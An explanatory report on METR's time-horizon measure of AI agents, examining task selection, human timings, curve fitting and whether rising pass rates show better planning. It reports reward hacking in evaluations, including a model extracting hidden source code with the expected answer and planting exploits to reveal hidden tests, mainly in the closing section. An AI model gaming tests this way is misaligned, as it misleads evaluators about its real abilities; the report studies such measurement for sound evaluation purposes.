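# What frontier models' success rates on software tasks show about their ability to plan and carry out multistage work

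## What is measured and what is inferred from it

A time horizon measures what an AI system can do by the time skilled people need for the same work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has applied it to models going back to 2019. METR records only how often a system passes each of a fixed set of tasks, most of them in software. Over those years, time horizons have grown from seconds to days, and many readers take this growth as evidence that AI systems are getting better at planning and carrying out multistage work. Whether higher pass rates show better planning depends on what makes a task long and how the systems pass it.

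### One task from instruction to score

The systems tested are agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools. The model issues a command, receives the result and uses it to choose the next command. The software around the model, called the scaffold, provides its tools and memory and limits how much text and time it can use. METR tries out scaffolds on a small practice set before each test, because a poorly suited one can cause failures that have little to do with the model.

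Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled a suite of 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the time horizon. The easiest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the hardest takes eight hours and involves making a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster without breaking any of its functions. A task between these extremes is to write a short program that converts data from one format to another. The instructions leave out the conversion rules, so whoever takes on the task has to work them out from example files.

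To find out how long such a task takes people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and asks them to finish it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's human time is the average of the successful attempts, though for some tasks METR has to rely on an estimate. Kwa and colleagues put the conversion task at 56 minutes.

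The agent then starts from the same instructions. It might open the example files, guess at a rule, write a program, run it on the examples and correct any errors. When it submits its work, an automatic check called a verifier decides whether the work passes. Where a verifier gives a score on a scale, Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark to represent human performance, usually the target score that the people were working towards. An agent can also pass without doing the intended work, which is called reward hacking, for instance by writing a program that prints the expected answers without converting anything. METR searches the runs for signs of this, and human reviewers check the suspicious ones before the score is final.

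METR now runs each agent six times on each task, and the agent's success rate is the share of attempts that pass. Success rates tend to fall as tasks take humans longer. METR fits a curve to these rates to estimate the agent's chance of success at any human completion time, and the agent's 50% time horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon is defined the same way and was four to six times shorter in the 2025 paper. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human ten hours. METR (2026) stresses that the horizon measures human labour rather than the agent's running time, which is usually much shorter.

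### Multistage work and the abilities it needs

In a multistage task, later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Much lengthy work is not multistage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with the current figures, gives the example of a thousand maths problems that take one hour each. A thousand people could solve them in parallel, so METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The page's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes further faults that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand.

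Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar definition in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* by studying failures. They call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on tracking the state of the work, maintaining dependencies or recovering from problems. They avoid defining it by the number of steps because an agent that keeps failing can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty.

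This kind of work requires at least four abilities. Planning means choosing and ordering steps towards a goal, and revising them when something changes. Execution means carrying out those steps correctly in sequence. Error correction means noticing and repairing mistakes by checking one's understanding of the work against the files and messages. Judgement means deciding what is worth doing, which includes recognising a good result when no test for one exists.

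One run that Wang and colleagues describe contains separate failures of planning, execution and error correction. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up in the directory, which was a bad plan. It then sent its question to a different colleague, which was bad execution. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. Two log entries indicated a problem, but the agent acted on neither. The run hardly tested the agent's judgement about what was worth doing, because the instructions had fixed the goal.

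Agents often failed to notice errors in the wider sample. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, and in 72% of them the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and because the sample includes only failures, it can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. But the results do suggest that noticing an error is a separate ability, which an agent can lack even when the evidence is in its log.

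### Who draws the inference

The most prominent official example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for policymakers by independent experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries. The report says that AI systems struggle with long-term planning and that agents often lose track of their progress as tasks grow longer. It adds, "Large-scale evaluations confirm this pattern", and cites METR's evaluations, in which the best systems of the time had a 50% success rate on software tasks of just over two hours and reached 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes. The report thus treats failure on long tasks as evidence of weak planning. Newer models far exceed those figures, so the same reasoning would now lead to the conclusion that planning has improved.

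Bengio and colleagues come close to drawing that conclusion in their chapter on loss of control, which deals with scenarios where people could regain control of an AI system only at extreme cost or not at all. They argue that such a scenario would probably require a system to carry out complex multi-step plans over long periods. They found that agents could not yet do this, but that "the time horizons on which agents can autonomously operate are lengthening rapidly". However, METR explains on its page that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Bengio and colleagues do warn elsewhere that the tasks lack the incomplete information and coordination of real software work, and so may overstate progress.

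The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, makes the same inference. It states that agents combine tool use with task planning to complete "longer and more complex sequences of tasks independently", and cites METR's page. It also uses a version of METR's chart to illustrate the statement that the time horizons over which AI systems "can operate are growing", but adds that reliability in complex real-world tasks remains insufficient.

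Safety bodies care about the point because they count planning among the abilities that could make a system dangerous. Bengio and colleagues' list of capabilities relevant to loss of control begins with acting autonomously, developing and executing plans, and reaching long-term goals despite obstacles. AI companies have a more immediate stake. Kwa and colleagues note that many have committed to using measures of specific capabilities to decide which safeguards their models need. A company that relies on time horizons will introduce safeguards earlier than necessary if the horizons overstate planning ability, and too late if agents can plan in ways that software tasks never require. Forecasters also rely on the measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very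 capable AIs."

### The chain of inference

The inference from success rates to planning ability has four steps: newer models pass longer tasks, longer tasks have more stages that depend on earlier ones, passing them therefore takes planning, and the ability carries over to other multistage work. The argument requires all four to hold. Together they make a claim about construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures the ability it is said to measure.

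**Newer models pass longer tasks.** This is the best supported of the four. Kwa and colleagues found a 50% time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025), with a doubling time of about seven months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the newest models' horizon at about a working week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The link holds only if the human times are roughly right and the verifiers reject work that only looks finished. If every human time were too long by the same factor, the correct horizon for each model would be shorter by that factor, but the growth from model to model would be unchanged. An error that affected only the longest tasks would matter more, because those tasks separate the newest models from one another.

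Inferring planning ability from the length of the tasks a model completes assumes that longer tasks have more dependent stages. But a task can also take a long time because a person must first read unfamiliar documentation or make many similar edits. METR excludes tasks that split easily into independent pieces. This removes the most obvious cases, but it does not guarantee that an eight-hour task has more stages than a one-hour task. Popular accounts tend not to address this. For example, Fox writes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the longer the horizon, "the more complex the tasks" a model can solve.

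In a side experiment, Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix issues in METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers took to make the same repairs. Some of the extra time no doubt went into learning the code, which could count as a stage of its own, but human time clearly depends on who does the task as well as on how the task is built. To establish a link between human time and task structure, someone would have to count the dependencies inside the tasks and compare the counts with the human times.

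A model that passes longer tasks may not be better at planning, because better execution could also explain its success. An agent that makes fewer slips per step will get further through a long task even if its plans are no better than before. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025), which first announced the measure, justifies looking at task length partly on the grounds that agents seem to struggle with "stringing together longer sequences of actions" more than with single steps. Either poor planning or unreliable execution would produce that pattern.

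Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability, adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use, and did not list planning. They also sorted 31 failed runs of GPT-4 and 32 of the later model o1 by type of failure. Runs that failed because the agent kept repeating an action that had not worked fell from 12 to 2, while failures from poor planning or poor choice of tools rose from 4 to 6. These counts are very small, and o1 was failing at harder tasks, so they do not show that planning did not improve. They are consistent with the view that much of the early progress came from correcting errors.

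A task with many stages for a person may have only a few for an agent. According to METR's page, agents take fewer actions than people because they need to look up less and can often write in one go code that a person would build up by trial and error. Stronger evidence for planning would come from tests that hold execution fixed and vary the plan, or that change something halfway through and record whether the agent revises its steps.

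A model's success rate on software tasks may not carry over to other multistage work. The suite behind METR's figures up to the summer of 2026 consists mostly of self-contained software tasks with clear instructions and automatic checks. In such tasks the model does not have to decide what is worth doing or how to recognise success, so a high success rate is weak evidence of judgement. Training may widen the gap between performance on these tasks and on other work. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favours the ones that score well, and this works best where a machine can do the scoring. METR (2026) concedes that a company could train on any task that METR can grade automatically, which makes it hard to build a test that does not overstate the models' wider ability.

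For these results to carry over, success on such tasks would have to predict success on other kinds of work, and the evidence so far is uneven. METR (2026) reports horizons in mathematics fairly similar to those in software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Part of that gap comes from poor perception, so it need not mean that the agents plan any worse there. The results on judgement are harder to explain in this way. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and the staff who scored the designs found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review.

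## Timing people, running agents and fitting the success curve

Errors can enter a time horizon at every stage of METR's procedure: choosing the tasks, timing people, running the agents and fitting the curve.

### Choosing the tasks

The 170 tasks in the 2025 suite came from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven eight-hour research problems in machine learning. Kwa and colleagues wrote the remaining 66, the Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), to include models from before 2023. Each is a single step that takes a person between one and 30 seconds.

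In January 2026, METR replaced this suite with *Time Horizon 1.1*, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

The revision made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days with the old tasks to 131 days with the new ones. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

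A few tasks can also have a large effect on a leading model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 post by the pseudonymous shash42, points out that the best models of that year had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which the suite had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could train for them, even by accident. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa of METR explains that the team did the minimum needed for a solid enough result, because making tasks and timing people are very expensive. Kwa adds that the small number of tasks was fine at first but had become a problem as models improved.

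In a March 2026 note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Alexander Barry of METR recalculated models' time horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the 228-task suite. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from leaving out RE-Bench, which contributes only five tasks to the suite. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so Barry suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

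### Timing people

For the 2025 paper, people made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They had an average of about five years of relevant experience but were new to the code they worked on. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* values. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean gives less weight to a single very slow attempt. According to Kwa's note for METR, ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer.

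Nathan Witkin criticises these timings in the Transformer essay *Against the METR graph*. METR found its HCAST engineers mainly through its staff's professional networks, and Witkin estimates that each task had only about three successful timings. Witkin argues that timings from so few people in one social circle don't generalise to software engineers at large. Kwa partly agrees, conceding that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster.

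Witkin also objects that METR paid people by the hour, so that slower work earned more. The rate was $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for success and for speed. Whoever finished a task fastest received a bonus equal to their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on it. If the average was four hours, the speed bonus was worth four hours' pay, so working an extra hour raised a person's expected earnings only if it reduced their chance of the bonus by less than 25 percentage points. People with little hope of finishing first could therefore earn more by working slowly, and the scheme may well have lengthened some of the times. Witkin doesn't estimate by how much.

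An appendix to METR's 2025 paper, which Witkin quotes, provides firmer evidence. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to use a common networking tool. The time spent on instructions is a very small share of an eight-hour task, so it distorts the timings of short tasks most.

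Familiarity with the code makes a larger difference. In the side experiment where the maintainers of METR's code worked 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors, Kwa and colleagues also tested agents on the same issues. The agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. A horizon should therefore be read as the time a newcomer to the code would need. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work for someone who knows the code. This is only a rough guide because the ratio comes from a small set of issues in one organisation's code. But METR agrees that its human times are probably too long for professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs.

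METR's treatment of failed attempts has the opposite effect. In 2025, people succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and METR left the failed attempts out of the human times. abstractapplic (2025), a pseudonymous contributor of one HCAST task, criticises this in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. People could drop a task when they were making no progress, and most had to stop at about eight hours, so the slowest attempts were rarely counted.

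Suppose that two people finish a task in three and five hours, and a third is still working when time runs out at eight. The geometric mean of the two successes is 3.9 hours. If METR counted the third attempt as an eight-hour success, the mean would be 4.9 hours, which would still be too low because the third person needed more than eight. Kwa says METR leaves failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, but accepts that including them would lengthen the human times.

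Researchers or other experts estimated the human times for 21 tasks in the 2025 suite, about one in eight. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, who reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share at 29% for the 228-task suite. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the rest rely on estimates.

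### Running the agents

In its 2025 paper, METR gave each agent about eight attempts at each task. An agent's repeated attempts at the same task tend to end the same way, so adding more tasks improves the estimate much more than adding more attempts.

The scaffold can change the results. In January 2026 METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and ran five models on the 2025 tasks in both. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 minutes in Inspect. The horizon for o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Only GPT-4o's and o3's success rates differed by more than chance would explain, and METR concludes that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the wording of its prompts. When METR repeated the comparison on the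 larger suite with three models, no horizon changed by more than three minutes.

An agent can also fail because it reaches its limit on text or time. These failures make the estimated horizon too short, so METR checks after the runs whether the limits were high enough. If reviewers miss a run in which the agent cheated, the estimate will be too long.

### Fitting the curve

METR fits its curve with logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that are either yes or no. It works with the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's chance of passing. As Nguyen and Fithian write it, the formula is:

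log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* · log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the human time, and the logarithm on the left is the natural one. The number *a* reflects the agent's ability, and *b* is the slope, or how steeply its chances fall as tasks get longer. Since log₂(*t*) rises by one whenever *t* doubles, every doubling of the human time lowers the log-odds by *b*. At the 50% horizon, *h*, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so *a* must equal *b* · log₂(*h*). The formula can then take a simpler form:

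log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* · log₂(*h* / *t*)

A hypothetical agent might have a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6. A three-hour task is two doublings shorter than 12 hours, so the log-odds of success are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. That makes the odds about 3.3 to 1, or a 77% chance. A 48-hour task is two doublings longer, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the chance is 23%.

| Human time | Doublings from the horizon | Log-odds | Chance of success |
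|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 3 shorter | 1.8 | 86% |
| 3 hours | 2 shorter | 1.2 | 77% |
| 6 hours | 1 shorter | 0.6 | 65% |
| 12 hours | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 24 hours | 1 longer | −0.6 | 35% |
| 48 hours | 2 longer | −1.2 | 23% |

An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing that by the slope gives 2.3 doublings, which puts the 80% horizon at about 2.4 hours. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on the slope. If *b* were 1, the same agent would have an 80% horizon of 4.6 hours. The four- to sixfold gap in the 2025 paper corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69.

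METR reads both the 50% and 80% horizons off one curve with two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement of reliability. In a note for METR, Kwa explains that if an agent gets better at the long tasks it passes only 20% of the time, the curve becomes flatter and the agent's 80% horizon can fall. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve but says the suite has too few tasks to support many more adjustable numbers.

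For each agent, METR chooses the values of *a* and *b* that make the agent's actual passes and failures most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A task from a family of nine therefore counts a third as much as a task with no others like it.

This way of fitting heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. If an agent fails a task after the curve gave it a 99.9% chance of success, the penalty is nearly five times as large as if the curve had given it 77%. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a few such failures can flatten the whole curve. Barry demonstrated this for METR by changing Claude Opus 4.6's record so that every task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a pass. The new record was strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon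 nearly doubled to more than two hours.

Until 3 March 2026, a mistake in METR's analysis also flattened the curves. The analysis penalized steep slopes, a form of regularization, which is a common way to keep estimates from becoming extreme. For a strong agent, most tasks in the suite are shorter than its horizon, so the results determine the upper part of the curve and the formula extrapolates the rest. If the curve falls too gently from there, the estimated 50% horizon is too long. For weak agents, most tasks are longer than the horizon, and the same flattening tends to make the estimate too short. The mistake therefore exaggerated the difference between weak and strong models. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

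Barry then tried other curve shapes, some of which allow a small chance of failure on even the easiest task. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. To compare the curves, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope for all agents made the best predictions. Estimating a separate slope for each agent, as METR does in its published figures, seems to add more noise than information.

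METR estimates the uncertainty in a horizon by bootstrapping. It redraws the task families, tasks and attempts at random thousands of times, recalculates the horizon each time, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the 2025 suite, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. On the larger suite its horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a range from just under 3 hours to just over 12 hours. The human times stay fixed, so the ranges don't include any error in the timings.

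### How timing errors affect the trend

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results in November with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 12 hours could be anything from about five hours to 28.

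The ranges around the horizons widened by only 14%, compared with a possible shift of 2.3 times, because the widening reflects random errors. Many of these cancel out across tasks, unlike a systematic error such as hiring people who are slower than the typical engineer at every task.

Even random errors in the human times can bias the result for the strongest models. Barry's analysis for METR suggests that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true human time, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some tasks will appear among the longest only because their recorded times are too high, and an agent that passes them gets credit for more difficult work than it did. To estimate the effect, Barry added extra noise to the human times, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this suggested that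 the 50% horizon should be 25 to 40% lower, but Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Barry did not account for failed human attempts, and correcting for those would raise the horizon, so neither correction alone gives a reliable figure.

Defenders of METR's chart usually point out that the doubling time barely moves. One reader replied to Witkin's essay in Transformer that the interesting part is the straight line on a logarithmic scale, whatever the exact values on the axis. Witkin answers that the errors in the human times vary between tasks. A specialist might finish a long task in a fraction of the time METR recorded, but could save little time on a very short one. If so, the correct times for the longest and shortest tasks are closer together than METR's, and the true doubling time is longer.

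Kwa responds in a note for METR that the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows with length would have little effect on the doubling time. The arithmetic supports this for the trend as a whole. If the human times were correct for the shortest tasks but three times too long for the longest, the true range would be 11.7 doublings instead of 13.3, and the doubling time would be 14% longer. But if the whole error arose between tasks of one hour and tasks of 16 hours, the four apparent doublings in that range would shrink to 2.4, and the doubling time there would be 66% longer. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, raised this concern about the acceleration that METR measured in 2025, because the human times for most of the longer tasks were estimated, not measured.

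ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would have the opposite effect to the bias Witkin identifies. A typical engineer would then need longer for those tasks than METR recorded, and correcting the times would make recent progress look faster. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the available data and has asked METR for more.

Defenders of the trend also point to other benchmarks that show similar growth. Witkin replied in the comments at Transformer that many of these rely on annotators' guesses about human time, and that AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. If several benchmarks share the same errors, their agreement supports the trend less than it seems to. Still, neither side has shown that timing errors are large enough to remove most of the growth since 2019. There is much stronger reason to distrust the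 chart's exact horizon for a single model, or the changes it shows in the growth rate over a year or two.

### Replacing the straight line

METR's formula treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty. Going from five minutes to ten lowers an agent's log-odds by *b*, and so does going from five hours to ten. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 models. They replaced log₂(*t*) with a function that the data can shape:

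log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* · *f*(log₂(*t*))

The function *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and Nguyen and Fithian constrain it so that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer. The fitted curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, whereas METR's assumption implies a straight line throughout. Barry had also fitted splines, one for each model, but they predicted no better than the logistic curve with a single slope. Nguyen and Fithian use one spline for all the models, so each model's results help determine its shape.

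Their other version draws on item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing. These methods can estimate students' abilities and questions' difficulties at the same time, using only a record of which students answered which questions correctly. Here the AI models are the students and the tasks are the questions. Jonas Moss had already applied the theory to METR's data in a February 2026 post, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. Moss found that four different growth curves fitted the data about equally well and gave similar values for the past, but very different forecasts. Moss also concluded that METR's 80% horizons were off by an order of magnitude, a far larger error than any Barry found.

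In Nguyen and Fithian's version, a task's difficulty has three components: the amount that *f* predicts from its human time, an amount shared with the rest of its family, and an amount specific to the task. Two one-hour tasks can therefore differ in difficulty. The calculation also allows for the tendency of repeated runs to end the same way. To get an agent's success curve, they average its chance of success over the difficulties that tasks of a given length might have. If an agent had a 90% chance on half of all one-hour tasks and a 30% chance on the other half, its curve would be at 60% for one hour.

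A more flexible curve always fits the data used to fit it at least as well as a simpler one does, so Nguyen and Fithian tested how well each version predicted new results. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each version to four of them and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been left out once. They kept each family in a single group because tasks in the same family are so similar that seeing one would make the others easier to predict.

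Nguyen and Fithian scored the predictions in four ways. The first score is the penalty for confident errors that METR uses in fitting. The second, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the predicted chance and the outcome, so a prediction of 77% scores 0.05 if the agent passes and 0.59 if it fails. The other two test the 50% and 80% horizons directly, by penalizing failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and passes on longer ones. The score for the 50% horizon penalizes both equally, while the score for the 80% horizon penalizes such a failure four times as heavily as such a pass. They calculated each score with three ways of weighting tasks and families, which made 12 comparisons.

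Both of their versions scored better on average than the single-slope logistic curve in all 12 comparisons, and that curve had beaten METR's published method in all but one. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, most of them from around the time of GPT-4. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's original 95% ranges. For the strongest models, the new curves nearly coincide with the old one, so the method revises the time horizons of earlier models more than theirs.

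Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability score, *a*, without converting it into time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. The researchers suggest that METR may inadvertently be estimating this kind of general ability on its tasks. If so, METR's chart is still a useful record of progress, but "hours of human work" describes it less exactly.

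Testing on held-out tasks cannot show whether the human times are right, because the held-out tasks have the same kinds of timings and estimates as the rest. Nguyen and Fithian assume in their analysis that the times are sound. They also warn that *f* could bend again, rather than continue in a straight line, beyond 30 hours, where the 228-task suite ends. Kinniment and colleagues went beyond that range in November 2026 with an updated evaluation. According to Newsroom America, it includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

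## Reading the figures for the newest models

In the three years after GPT-4's release, the longest 50% horizon METR had measured grew from a few minutes to about 12 hours. METR remeasured only some models when it changed its task suite in January 2026, so any comparison between two models should use horizons measured on the same suite.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, 2025 suite | 50% horizon, January 2026 suite (95% range) | 80% horizon |
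|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min (1.6 to 6.9 min) | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 1 h (32 min to 1 h 46 min) | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) | 20 min (2025 suite) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 26 min | 1 h 41 min (58 min to 2 h 50 min) | 20 min (2025 suite) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) | 25 min (2025 suite) |
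| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) | just over 1 h (January 2026 suite) |

Most of the 50% figures come from METR's announcement of the January suite. The range for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the 80% figures for 2025 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Of the January-suite figures, only the one for Opus 4.6 includes METR's March correction to its curve-fitting, so the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was probably a little larger than the table shows.

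METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April 2026 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May. It warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, because it has too few staff to test them all. In May, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 still had no published horizon.

### What a 50% or 80% chance means

An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

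This limits how much a user can gain by trying again. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, a second attempt would raise the chance of at least one success to 75%. With GPT-5's pattern, a second attempt helps only on the third of tasks with mixed results. If each attempt at those tasks has a 50% chance, at least one of two attempts succeeds on about 58% of all tasks, and the user still has to recognise which attempt worked.

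The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has also widened. The 50% horizon was about five times the 80% horizon for o3 and GPT-5, but more than ten times for Opus 4.6. In METR's formula, that corresponds to a fall in the slope *b* from about 0.6 to 0.4. Opus 4.6 may have learned to complete some very long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. But a few failures on very easy tasks may account for most of the increase, because the ratio fell close to that of earlier models when Barry counted all the shortest tasks as passes.

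Readers of *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, noticed the same divergence. One wrote that Opus 4.6 appeared to be a large jump on the 50% chart but lay close to the line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on the 80% chart. Another reported that some METR staff thought noise had inflated the 50% estimates for recent models.

Whether a forecast looks right can also depend on the threshold. A commenter on tdo's post pointed out that one curve from AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of just over one hour in February 2026. Anyone who compared the 12-hour figure with that curve would have thought progress was ahead of the forecast.

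### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models pass so much of it that their scores no longer distinguish them. METR can estimate an agent's 50% horizon precisely only if its suite has many tasks that the agent usually fails. The January suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

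The first suite had a similar shortage at shorter task lengths, with 14 tasks between one and four hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. METR found that adding longer tasks in January lowered the upper end of Opus 4.5's range from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But Opus 4.6 was released within weeks, and the upper end of its range was 5.5 times the estimate.

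That range, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the rate METR measured for models released since 2023. It extends much further above the estimate than below it because the suite has many tasks shorter than five hours, which can rule out a much lower horizon, but few long enough to rule out a higher one. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest tasks in the suite, which take people about 30 hours.

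A flatter success curve makes the problem worse. If better luck raised an agent's whole curve enough to turn a 50% chance of success into 55%, its 50% horizon would become about 25% longer with o3's slope and about 40% longer with Opus 4.6's flatter slope.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January suite. Measured horizons of 20 hours for one model and 30 for another would not establish which was better, but they would be good evidence that both could do far longer tasks than GPT-5.

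Cheating can make the figures even less certain. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR concluded that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. It also believes the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

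Suppose an agent passes 60% of day-long tasks but cheats in a third of those passes. If METR counts the cheating runs as failures, the pass rate falls to 40%. With a slope of 0.4 and the same log-odds shift across the rest of the curve, the 50% horizon would fall to about a quarter of its original length.

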